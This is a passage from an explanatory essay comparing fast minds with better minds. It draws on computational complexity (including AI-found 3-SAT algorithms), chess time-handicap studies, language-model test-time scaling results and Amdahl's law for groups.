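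Simulating a mind by hand is also very slow. Suppose the better mind does 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the common estimate for a human brain, and a person needs ten seconds for each operation. Simulating one second of the better mind's thought would take her 317 million years, so she would need a speed-up of 10<sup>16</sup> to keep pace. If a computer emulated her at a million times her normal speed, she would still need 317 years. That computer would be doing 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, enough to run the better mind at a million times its normal speed, so anyone who had the better mind's program would do better to run it directly.

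### Who finds the program?

Bostrom lists three ingredients for his genius dogs: twenty poodles, nanotechnology and a universal intelligence algorithm. To match a better mind without help, a fast ordinary mind has to discover the algorithm.

An ordinary mind can't match a better one by trying every program in turn, even if it runs very fast. A mind that started at the Big Bang, ran a million times faster than a person, and tested one program in every second of its own time would by now have tested about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> programs. That is fewer than the number of possible programs ten characters long.

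Deutsch describes the search for understanding as a search through a space of ideas "far too large to be searched exhaustively", with no fixed objective, because thinkers revise their goals as they go. People make progress by guessing and criticising their guesses, and the guesses have to be good. Since a fast mind would guess and criticise the same way as a slow one, it would make the same progress sooner. At a million times human speed, a mathematician would do 27 years of work in 14 minutes. That could be extremely valuable if an ordinary mathematician would reach the missing idea in 27 years, or even in 27,000, but more guesses won't help if none of them would ever come near it.

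So even if Deutsch's claim about range is true, and two minds can both reach an idea, one may need an afternoon and the other longer than the universe has existed.

### Boredom, mistakes and a very long notebook

Bostrom saw that the poodles would eventually get bored and make mistakes, so he wanted twenty of them. At each step, the dog house outputs whatever most of the dogs chose, and any dog that chose differently gets a virtual electric shock.

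The vote helps a great deal. Suppose each dog errs on one step in a hundred, independently of the others. At least ten of the twenty would have to err on the same step to prevent a correct majority, which would happen about once in 600 trillion steps. A mind that does 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would still fail once or twice in every second of its thought, even if each operation took only one step. With forty dogs, the failures would come about 2.8 million years apart. But the calculation assumes that the dogs err independently, and dogs with the same training and the same dull job might well get bored and make mistakes at the same time.

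A person working alone can't rely on a majority vote to correct her mistakes. If she makes an average of one mistake per thousand steps, her chance of completing 10,000 steps without a mistake is about 1 in 22,000. She could check her work, though this would take more steps, or her operators could replace her with a rested copy whenever she got tired. Replacing her does no harm when she is following a program by rote, because everything the copy needs is written down, but it does harm research, because the copy has her notes but lacks any understanding she didn't record.

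Written notes don't fully make up for a small memory either. Say a researcher writes 1,000 words of notes a day for a thousand years, filling about 730,000 pages. If the discovery she wants lies in a connection between two of those pages, comparing every pair at a minute each would take her 507,000 years, or six months of wall-clock time at a million times human speed. If it requires three pages side by side, checking every combination would take more than 120,000 years even at that speed. A good index or a hunch about where to look would shorten the search. A mind that could hold all the notes at once might see the connection without searching.

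One participant in the same LessWrong discussion of Deutsch's view turns this into a general objection. Only a machine with unlimited memory is truly universal, and people have neither unlimited memory nor brains that they can wipe and reload. The limit on how much a person can hold in memory therefore also limits which theories they can entertain. Deutsch answers that technology can extend a person's memory to match any rival's. That may be right, but a person with a vastly larger working memory is no longer an ordinary mind that merely runs faster.

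### What a million-fold speed-up buys

How far speed goes depends on how quickly the cost of a problem grows. Many problems involve a search in which every step offers several choices. With *b* choices at each step, a search *d* steps deep has to examine *b*<sup>*d*</sup> possibilities. A mind that runs *k* times faster can examine *k* times as many in the same time, so it can search *x* steps further, where *b*<sup>*d* + *x*</sup> = *k* × *b*<sup>*d*</sup>. Solving for *x* gives

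*x* = log *k* / log *b*.

If *k* is a million, the mind can search about 20 steps deeper when each step has two options, and 6 steps deeper when each has ten, regardless of how deep it could search before.

Speed helps much more when the work grows more slowly with the problem's size. If the work grows as the square of the size, as it does when comparing pairs of pages, a million-fold speed-up allows a problem 1,000 times larger. The table gives more examples. Subset Sum is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. The figures for it and for the travelling salesman problem are the approximate running times of the best known algorithms, taken from Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow.

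| Task of size *n* | Cost grows as | What a million-fold speed-up allows |
|---|---|---|
| Reading *n* pages | *n* | A million times as many pages |
| Comparing every pair of *n* pages | *n*<sup>2</sup> | 1,000 times as many pages |
| Comparing every set of three pages | *n*<sup>3</sup> | 100 times as many pages |
| Subset Sum with *n* numbers | 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> | 40 more numbers |
| Travelling salesman with *n* cities | 2<sup>*n*</sup> | 20 more cities |
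| Opening a lock with *n* ten-digit dials | 10<sup>*n*</sup> | 6 more dials |

In chess, searching more selectively can help more than searching faster. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that examined all of them could look just under four moves further ahead (counting each side's moves separately) if it ran a million times faster. If it instead examined only the six most promising moves in each position, it could look about 20 moves ahead in the time it used to take to look 10 ahead, and about 40 in the time it used to take to look 20 ahead. The benefit of selectivity therefore grows with the depth of the search. Speed has mattered too, since Deep Blue also needed a supercomputer, so Deutsch overstates the case when he says that every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from this kind of selectivity.

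Walsh also argues that even exponential growth in computing power can't keep up with problems whose computing requirements grow faster than exponentially, and that no amount of power will solve problems that no algorithm can solve. He concedes that such results often concern the worst case, and that rules of thumb often work well enough in AI programs. Yampolskiy adds that a superintelligence needn't solve the impossible problems, because there are plenty of others.

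These limits apply to better minds as well as faster ones. If every method for a problem takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, even the most brilliant mathematician can't find a shortcut, and the faster of two minds will get further. A better mind has the advantage only where a better method exists and has yet to be found.

### A method that outruns any fixed speed-up

A discovery in October 2026 about 3-SAT, a famous problem in computer science, shows how large that advantage can be in theory. The problem is like planning a party under a list of conditions, each of which can be met in any of three ways, such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carl". The task is to decide whether any guest list meets all the conditions. With *n* possible guests there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> guest lists, so checking them all quickly becomes impractical as *n* grows.

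Cleverer methods had existed for years, and the best took about 1.307<sup>*n*</sup> steps, leaving aside smaller factors. With 33 or more guests, an ordinary mind using that method would finish before a million-fold faster mind that checked every list. With 100 guests, the method takes about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> times fewer steps than checking every list, which far outweighs a million-fold speed-up.

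But 1.307<sup>*n*</sup> is still exponential. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps, for some fixed *c* above zero. A stronger version says roughly that, for a wider family of such problems, no method does much better than checking every possibility. In January 2026, *An Invitation to “Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems”* described the stronger version as well accepted, though researchers had by then beaten brute force on many other hard problems.

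OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis in October, with algorithms that their AI models had found. The new running time is

2<sup>O(*n* × log log *n* / √log *n*)</sup>,

where the O allows for a constant factor. What matters is that the amount multiplying *n* in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. A million-fold speed-up only subtracts 20 from an exponent of *cn*, whatever the size of the problem, and a trillion-fold speed-up subtracts 40. The new algorithm's saving grows without limit. So for any fixed speed-up there is a problem size beyond which a slow mind with the new algorithm beats a fast mind with an exponential one.

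That size is far larger than any real input. Without the constant, the amount multiplying *n* is still 0.97 for a million variables (the guests, in the party example), and it falls to 0.13 only at about 2<sup>10,000</sup> variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input that would fit in any computer's memory. Its best version begins to do something cleverer at 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses (the conditions), while the observable universe contains roughly 2<sup>266</sup> atoms.

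Anthropic's algorithm is no more practical. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated the input size at which it would overtake the best earlier methods. With improvements, this crossover comes at about 2<sup>420</sup> clauses for a special case of the problem, down from 2<sup>33,858</sup>. For the general problem, it comes at about 2<sup>8.6 billion</sup> variables. Majdoddin also proves that, on a simplified model of the costs, no algorithm in a broad class of similar ones could overtake the earlier methods below about 2<sup>6,000</sup> variables, so improving the constants won't make the approach practical.

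In practice, engineers solve 3-SAT problems with programs that learn a new condition from each dead end to avoid repeating it. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat these programs. He explains in his earlier post that the refutation also gives nothing new for Subset Sum or the travelling salesman, because translating those problems into 3-SAT adds too many variables. In theory, too, much is unchanged. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) that many results that relied on the old hypothesis survive almost intact under a weaker one from 1990. The weaker hypothesis rules out, for example, solving 3-SAT in 2<sup>*n*<sup>0.99</sup></sup> steps, and the new algorithms aren't that fast.

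A million-fold speed-up therefore helps more than the new algorithm on any 3-SAT problem that anyone could write down. The practical case for better methods rests on older ones, such as the method that does better with 33 or more guests.

According to Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the new algorithm with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is 10.5 million words, or about 29 years of writing at 1,000 words a day. A person thinking and writing a million times faster would need 15 minutes. Twenty-nine years fits within a long career, so a good human researcher might have found the algorithm with the same amount of ordinary thinking. Nobody had done so in 27 years, but probably few experts had spent long trying to refute the hypothesis, since most believed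 it.

Within days of the answer coming out, two researchers posted simpler proofs. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained. They say the main ideas behind its constructions are their own, though they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible approaches. Deutsch would expect people to be able to understand such a result once they had it, but it is harder to say whether they would have found it by themselves, given enough time.

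## How much do answers improve with more thinking time?

Thinking faster can improve a mind's answers only as much as thinking longer would. Researchers have measured the effect of extra time over relatively short periods in people, chess programs and language models, and the gains generally shrink as thinking time grows.

### Chess players with less time

Chess provides the best evidence, because players work to a clock and a strong program can judge every move. Ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to take 64 per cent of the points, and one rated 400 above, 91 per cent. A good club player is rated about 1,600 and a world champion about 2,800.

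Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, compared the play of the same 20 grandmasters at two speeds. In 1998 and 1999, the Dutch town of Wijk aan Zee held a blitz tournament, with an average of 7.5 seconds a move, as well as its usual tournament, with an average of three minutes. Vidulich and Tsang took 104 pairs of games between the same opponents, left out standard openings, and used a chess program to compare the moves with the best it could find. With 7.5 seconds a move, the grandmasters erred on 27 per cent of moves and lost the equivalent of 0.38 pawns per move on average. With three minutes, 24 times as long, they erred on 20 per cent and lost 0.20 pawns, roughly half as much.

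The computer scientist Kenneth Regan (2024) expresses such losses in Elo points, using only the quality of the moves. *Time and Difficulty* takes 150 minutes for 60 moves as the standard. Players' moves are 240 points worse with 25 minutes and 575 points worse with five. Each doubling of time therefore gains about 144 points between five and 25 minutes, and about 93 points between 25 and 150 minutes.

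Online games give a similar figure. In some tournaments on the chess site Lichess, players can give up half their time before a game starts. According to the blog post *Fair time handicaps*, those who did so in five-minute games performed about 155 points below their rating. In one-minute games they performed 293 points below it, though at that pace some of the loss must come from having too little time to move the pieces.

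Some psychologists have argued that the best chess players hardly need time to think, because they recognize good moves at a glance. The usual evidence is Garry Kasparov's results when he played several strong opponents at once and had much less time for each move. Gobet and Simon, in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, considered the drop in his performance, from a rating of 2,750 to 2,646, slight. Vidulich and Tsang report that critics replied that a drop of that size would have taken the strongest player in the world to about 60th place. Both descriptions are fair, because a hundred points is small compared with the gap between Kasparov and a club player but large compared with the gaps between grandmasters.

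Magnus Carlsen was a more striking exception in the tiebreak games of the 2018 world championship. He had a quarter of the normal time, but Regan's *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018) estimates that he played at a level of 2,945, higher than in the slow games of the same match. The margin of error was ±190 points, however, and Regan accepts that the estimate for a winner can be too high when the opponent collapses.

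How much extra time helps also depends on the position. Vidulich and Tsang describe a laboratory study in which players talked aloud while they looked for the best move. The stronger players chose the first move they had mentioned 73 per cent of the time on easy positions, but only 22 per cent of the time on difficult ones, where the move they settled on was usually better than their first idea.

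Simply comparing chess players' fast and slow moves makes thinking longer look harmful, because players move at once when they can see what to do and think for a long time when they can't. In *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022) timed more than 80,000 moves by professionals and found that the quick ones were better. Once they allowed for the time spent on each move, however, players with more time left on the clock played better. Regan also found that quick moves were better among players rated between 2,000 and 2,200. Moves made within ten seconds were at the level of a 3,235-rated player, higher than any human has ever been rated, while those that took ten to 15 minutes were at the level of 1,235. To measure how much extra time helps, researchers have to set the limit themselves. The same applies to language models, which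 also tend to write most when they are stuck.

### Chess programs

A chess program doesn't get tired or nervous, so its gains from extra time are easier to measure. In 2016 Andreas Strangmüller had the program Komodo 9.3 play against itself, with one side getting twice as much time as the other. He ran 3,000 games at each of eight speeds. The table gives his results from the Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics*, along with the ratio of wins to losses calculated from them. The times are for a whole game, and each side also got a little extra time per move.

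| Time for the slower side | Elo gain over half that time | Draws | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 144 | 49% | 7.7 |
| 40 seconds | 133 | 54% | 8.7 |
| 80 seconds | 112 | 58% | 6.8 |
| 160 seconds | 101 | 63% | 7.6 |
| 320 seconds | 93 | 65% | 7.3 |
| 640 seconds | 73 | 70% | 5.8 |
| 1,280 seconds | 59 | 73% | 4.3 |
| 2,560 seconds | 51 | 77% | 4.3 |

With 256 times as much thinking, the rating rose by 766 points, more than the gap between a good club player and a master. But the last doubling added only about a third as many points as the first.

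Part of that decline comes from the way Elo works. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, a discussion among chess programmers, participants point out that strong programs draw more often, and draws pull ratings together. When the gain is calculated from wins and losses alone, it falls from 355 points to 254, a drop of 28 per cent instead of 65. Extra time loses value on either calculation, but how quickly depends on how the gain is measured.

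Stronger programs gain less from extra time. In *time odds matches*, a set of tests with later programs, going from one second to 16 gained 114 points for Stockfish 14 and 180 for Komodo Dragon 2.5. Even the last four doublings in Strangmüller's test gained more than these four did, at 276 points. A contributor to another programmers' discussion, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, explains that a program already close to perfect play has little left to gain.

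A chess program gains more from extra thinking time when it has very little to begin with. In 2013, Kai Laskos tested Houdini 3, starting from about 2,000 positions per move. The first doubling raised its rating by 303 Elo points, and the eleventh raised it by 79.

### Ways to spend a language model's thinking budget

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) sorts the ways a language model can use extra computation by what the computation produces. Extra computation can lengthen a single chain of reasoning, generate many complete answers from which one is chosen, or run a search that scores unfinished chains and extends the promising ones.

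The first is closest to a person thinking for longer. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a simple way to control how long a model reasons, tried on a model called s1-32B. If the model is still reasoning when it reaches a limit, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model has to answer. If the model is about to stop too soon, the software suppresses that marker and adds the word "Wait", and the model carries on. Muennighoff and colleagues introduced the method in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025) and used it to raise the model's score on the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition from 50 to 57 per cent, a gain of two problems.

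With many separate attempts, almost everything depends on how the final answer gets chosen. Suppose a model solves a problem on one attempt in a hundred, and a perfect checker can recognize a correct solution. If *p* is the chance of success on each attempt and *m* is the number of attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

If each independent attempt at a problem has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent for 100 attempts and over 99 per cent for 500. Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found similar gains on real software faults, where test programs can check a repair. One model fixed 15.9 per cent of the faults when it had one attempt at each, and 56 per cent when it had 250.

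Without a checker, the usual method is to choose the most common answer by vote. This works well if the model gives the right answer more often than any other. But suppose it gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time. A vote among thousands of attempts would then almost always choose the wrong answer, making it less reliable than a single attempt. Brown and colleagues found that voting stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

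An unreliable checker also limits what more attempts can achieve. Suppose the model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has a checker that passes every correct solution and one in a hundred wrong ones. About half of the solutions it passes will be wrong, however many attempts the model makes. If the checker passed only one in 10,000 wrong solutions, about 99 per cent of the solutions it passed would be right. So a fast mind that can recognize a good answer gains far more from its speed than one that can't. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from research on language models. It finds that extra computation helps when it produces varied attempts and there is a reliable way to judge or combine them, and that length alone doesn't improve answers.

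### Where longer reasoning stops helping

A common rule of thumb is that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the budget. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which credits the finding to Snell and colleagues (2024), gives it as

accuracy ≈ *a* × log(tokens) + *b*,

where *a* and *b* are constants for the model and the task. Every doubling of the budget then adds the same number of percentage points, so each further point costs more than the last. The guide adds that each task has a best budget, after which returns fall off sharply.

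GPT-6 Astra's results on the Artificial Analysis index flatten sooner than this formula suggests. The model gained about 11 index points for each doubling of tokens between the low and medium effort levels, but about three per doubling between medium and max.

More reasoning can also make answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) measures the benefit of each extra stretch of reasoning as well as the final accuracy, and counts the answers that switch between right and wrong as the reasoning budget grows. The benefit shrinks as the budget rises, and eventually extra reasoning does harm because more answers switch from right to wrong than from wrong to right. How much reasoning is worthwhile also depends on the model. R1-32B continues to benefit at budgets where s1-32B no longer does, though as their names indicate, they are about the same size.

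AI agents, which take actions as well as writing text, have similar trouble. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests of five models in four domains. Each agent had a budget, measured by the amount of text in its working record, and had to continue until the budget was used up. Accuracy levelled off, and agents failed some tasks with a long budget that they had solved with a short one. This happened partly because the growing record interfered with their original reasoning, and partly by chance, since each run started from the beginning and could take a different route.

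These results may understate how well a fast mind would do, because the testers didn't let the agents stop. A fast mind could stop once it had solved the problem. If it can save its best answer so far and replace it only with a better one, extra time can't make its answer worse. But this again requires it to check which answer is better.

### People and AI agents over 32 hours

For work that takes longer than the minutes spent on a chess move or exam question, the best-known comparison is *RE-Bench*, which Wijk and colleagues at METR published in November 2024. It has seven tasks in machine-learning research, such as making code run faster on an AI chip. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each, and METR gave the same tasks to agents built on the leading models of the time.

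With two hours for each task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but the experts gained much more from extra time.

The 32-hour figure for people is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, not the result of 32 hours of continuous thought. METR also split the agents' time into separate attempts. The change between two hours and eight is better evidence about sustained thought, because the experts were continuing the same work. They had a quarter of the agents' score at two hours and caught up by eight, no doubt partly because they had spent much of the first two hours reading the task and getting started.

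The idea that agents think fast but not very deeply is now out of date for this sort of work, although it fits their early lead. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Agents can now make good use of long budgets, at least where they can check their results, but tests that forced them to keep going found a plateau.

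### Different minds on equal budgets

If speed were all that mattered, two minds with the same budget would do about equally well. They often don't.

In *Thinker*, Chung, Du and Fu (2025) trained two small language models to answer questions in stages. A model first had to answer within 1,000 tokens. It then got up to 6,000 tokens to check that answer and, if it judged the answer wrong, up to another 6,000 to find a better one. Whenever this last stage succeeded in training, the model also had to summarize its reasoning briefly enough for the first stage, so that it would learn to find the solution sooner.

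On seven sets of mathematics and science questions, one of the models averaged 27.9 per cent after this training, compared with 24.9 per cent after ordinary training. Its fast answers alone reached 26.8 per cent, so most of the improvement remained even without longer thinking, because the training had given the model better first ideas. The second model had the same design and token limits, but it had already learned from the written reasoning of a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. It averaged 49.8 per cent. The two models may have used different shares of their token limits, but the 22-point gap between them is far larger than the gain the slow stage gave the first model.

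Chess programs have improved in the same way. Stockfish 8, from 2016, would play at about 3,000 Elo, well above Kasparov's rating, on an ordinary home computer from 1997. It would examine far fewer positions than Deep Blue did on its supercomputer but choose better moves.

Among human chess players, too, most of the difference in skill is present even when they have little time to think. In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, the psychologist Bruce Burns compared blitz results with ratings from slow games. Players' finishing order in five-minute games accounted for 64 to 81 per cent of the variation in the order of their ratings. Slow games improve everyone's play but change the ranking much less.

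Extra time can still make up for some lack of ability. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a small model given several times the computation per answer can match a model that is larger by the same factor. Snell and colleagues found this on problems that the small model already solved some of the time. If the small model has a one-in-a-hundred chance of success on each attempt, 100 times the computation helps a great deal, but if the chance is one in a trillion, even a million attempts raise it only to about one in a million.

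Better methods can also have the same effect as a speed-up. They make training more efficient, and they cut the computation needed to run freely downloadable models at a given level of performance about threefold a year, according to an estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite. If that continued, answers of the same quality would need a millionth of the computation after 12 or 13 years.

### FrontierMath and the Jacobian conjecture

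Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by the research group Epoch AI. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version.

If the older model had gained five points for every doubling of its thinking budget, it would have needed roughly 18 to 19 doublings to close that gap, or about 370,000 times as much thinking, which would turn a one-hour run into 42 years. Even at 11 points per doubling, the best rate in GPT-6 Astra's index results, it would have needed about 340 times as much, turning an hour into two weeks. Models write at about the same speed as they did then, so longer chains of reasoning can't easily account for the rise. Running many attempts at once might account for more of it, but only if the older model sometimes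 got the problems right and there was a way to pick out the right answers.

So most of the improvement probably came from better thinking. A direct test would swap the thinking budgets of the 2025 and 2026 models. The effects of better thinking and more thinking are also hard to separate completely, because companies train models on long chains of reasoning that led to correct answers. A model that thought at length in training can need less thinking later, as in the experiment by Chung and colleagues.

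Mathematicians had failed for decades to settle the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomial formulas that move every point in a space to another point. It says that if the Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the formulas, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then other polynomial formulas can always reverse the move. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the example is extremely quick to verify, and that brute force was highly unlikely to find it.

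Three polynomials in three variables have 168 coefficients between them if no term has a degree above five. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10<sup>80</sup> sets of polynomials to try. A mind that worked a million times faster would need as long to try them all as the slower mind would need to try 10<sup>74</sup>. Allowing higher degrees or larger coefficients would make the search far longer.

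Tao's remark makes blind search an unlikely explanation, but the explanation could still be long thought that starts from a good idea of where to look.

### A million times the budget

A million-fold increase in thinking time is about 20 doublings. One way to estimate the total gain is to multiply the gain from the last measured doubling by 20, which assumes that every further doubling helps as much. The table gives this estimate for Regan's chess players, starting from the standard 150 minutes, and for Komodo 9.3, starting from its slowest games. It also shows two other ways to extrapolate from the same measurements.

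| How the gains continue | Chess players | Komodo 9.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling gains as much as the last measured rate | 1,850 points | 1,000 points |
| The gain shrinks by the same percentage each time | 400 points | 300 points |
| The gain shrinks by the same number of points each time until it reaches zero | 100 points | 70 points |

The measurements don't clearly rule out any of these assumptions, though the falling gains count against the first. Regan gives the program Stockfish 16 a rating of 3,544. A world champion with a million times the usual time would reach about 4,650 under the first assumption and beat it easily, but would reach only about 3,200 under the second and lose nearly every game that wasn't drawn.

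The formula for language models has a more basic problem, which is that it eventually predicts accuracy above 100 per cent. A model that scores 40 per cent and gains five points per doubling would get everything right after 12 doublings, and after 20 the formula would give it 140 per cent. The curve must flatten at some point, and a few early measurements can't show where. Genewein and colleagues note that curves predicting a model's abilities from the computation behind it have been very reliable over a limited range, but that they eventually level off and some simple ones have broken down.

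The measurements also cover a tiny part of the range. Regan's figures run from five minutes to 150, a factor of 30. A million times 150 minutes is 285 years on a single game. GPT-6 Astra spends about 19 minutes on a task at max effort, and a million times that is 36 years. In 36 years at its present speed, it would write around 50 billion tokens, far more than it could take into account at once.

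The curves could also underestimate the benefit of more thinking time, because they don't account for changes in the mind as it thinks. Language models usually don't change in this way. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* notes that, by default, extra reasoning on one problem leaves nothing in the model that it could use on the next. But people learn as they go. A grandmaster with 285 years to spend on one game could work out a new theory of the opening, or write a chess program that played better than she did.

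## Can many minds at normal speed replace one fast mind?

In a year, one person thinking a million times faster than normal does as much thinking as a million people at normal speed. If the work is proofreading a million unrelated letters, the fast person and the group finish at about the same time. On most other work the fast person has an advantage, because a group has to divide up the job and keep its members informed. But a group has more memory and usually more variety among its members, and teams of AI agents have sometimes beaten a single agent that was allowed as many steps as the whole team.

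### The case for the fast mind

*Superintelligence 5*, the reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, argues that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable collective at any task the collective can do. The post says that a collective can speed up a task only if the task can be divided, that it usually loses more to communication between the parts than a fast mind does, and that it can't produce any single item as quickly.

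A person who thinks a million times faster than normal could match a group of a million people by imitating them. Suppose the group would finish a project in a week. She could do the first minute of each member's work in turn, which would take her one minute of wall-clock time. She would then do everyone's second minute, already knowing what all of them had found in the first. Continuing this way, she would finish in a week too. The group can't imitate her when each of her thoughts depends on the one before, because only one member at a time would have anything to do.

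Members of large groups have serious trouble keeping up with one another's work. If a million researchers each write one paper a year, and a paper takes an hour to read, each would need 114 years of nonstop reading to get through a single year's papers. The fast researcher could read them all in an hour.

One commenter under the post thinks limited attention already holds science back. By the commenter's count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much, so the total number of advances hardly changed. Another commenter, who works on graphene, thinks the early scientists took the easy discoveries. Many people could have done the first graphene experiments, but each later one has been harder. A fast mind would avoid much of the attention problem, but it would find the remaining discoveries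 just as hard as a group would. Nobody in the discussion had evidence that could distinguish between the two explanations.

### Variety and memory

The post includes a counterexample to its own argument. Groups often include people with different knowledge and approaches, so they can do much more productive thinking than one person could. But according to the post, this isn't an advantage of collectives in general, since a single fast system could take different approaches at different times.

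The reply is convincing for knowledge. If it takes ten years to become an expert in a field, the fast person would need just over five minutes of wall-clock time. She could master a thousand fields in under four days, provided she didn't age or forget what she had learned.

Habits of thought are harder to vary. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 98 per cent of the time. One person who considers the question 101 times will tend to make the same mistake each time, so her most frequent answer may be right little more than 60 per cent of the time. She could argue the other side, but she might never notice the assumption she needed to question. A million copies of one person would have the same trouble, so the post is right that the advantage comes from how the minds differ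 rather than how many there are.

Genewein and colleagues trace the collective intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work and to the diversity that comes from specialisation. They regard it as an open question how much a group of identical language models, perhaps with different instructions, could gain from working together.

The imitation argument also leaves out memory. A million people can store what they know in a million brains, while the fast person has only one. When she takes over a group member's work, she has to remember where that member left off or read a note about it. If she reads notes for a minute before each minute of work, she takes twice as long as the group. With longer turns, she would spend less of her time reading notes, but each member's findings would reach the others later. To do at least as well as the group at everything, she would need a bigger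 memory as well as more speed.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a formula named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the most that extra workers can speed up a job. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) cites his 1967 paper for the point that steps that must be done in order put a hard limit on the gains from parallel work.

Suppose one worker would take one unit of time to do a job. A share *p* of the work can be split evenly among *N* workers, and the rest has to be done in order. The part done in order takes 1 − *p*, however many workers there are, and the split part takes *p*/*N*. The whole job therefore takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*, and

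speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*).

As *N* grows, *p*/*N* shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up can never exceed 1 / (1 − *p*). If nine-tenths of the work can be split, adding workers can never make it more than ten times faster. In a project that would take one person a year, a million people would finish the nine-tenths in 28 seconds but still need 36.5 days for the rest. The fast person would finish the whole project in 31.6 seconds, because her speed helps with both parts.

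| Share of the work that can be split | Speed-up with 10 people | With 1,000 people | With a million people | One person a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1,000,000 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 99.9999% | 10 | 999 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |

If even a millionth of a job has to be done in order, a million people working at normal speed are only half as fast as one person working a million times faster. In a year-long project, that millionth is about half a minute, and just explaining the project to someone could take that long.

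The formula overestimates what groups can do because it leaves out the time they spend communicating. If every member of a group of a million talked to every other member for one minute, the conversations would take nearly two years.

In another way, the comparison is unfair to large groups, because it assumes a job of fixed size. Large groups often take on larger jobs instead of finishing small ones sooner. If the part that must be done in order still takes 36.5 days, a million people could spend the rest of the year doing about 900,000 person-years of work that can be split. The fast person could do a million person-years in the whole year, so the group comes close to matching her. This holds only if the part done in order stays the same length while the rest of the job grows.

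### Work that has to be done in order

Liu and colleagues argue that many important problems can't be split well, and they use sudoku as an analogy. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many blanks independently, so several people could share the work. In a hard one, each blank depends on others, so the solver has to follow a long chain of reasoning. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra solvers speed up only the easy ones.

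Formally, a problem is parallel if a circuit made of layers of simple logic gates can solve it with few layers and without an enormous number of gates. "Few" means that the number of layers grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. Adding a million numbers is parallel in this sense. Half a million people could each add two of the numbers, a quarter of a million could add the results in pairs, and so on, reaching the total after 20 rounds. The fast person would have to do all 999,999 additions herself, but they would take her only about as long as one round takes the group.

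Liu and colleagues give Rule 110, a pattern that grows row by row, as one example of an inherently serial problem. Each cell in a row is black or white, and its colour in the next row depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Eight simple rules cover every case, but working out a distant row requires working through the rows before it.

People can share the work on a row, but they can't start the next row until that one is finished. Suppose a person at normal speed takes one second to work out a cell. If each row has a million cells, a group of a million people completes one row a second, and so does one person who works a million times faster. If each row has only 1,000 cells, 999,000 members of the group have nothing to do, and a million rows would take the group 11.6 days and the fast person 17 minutes.

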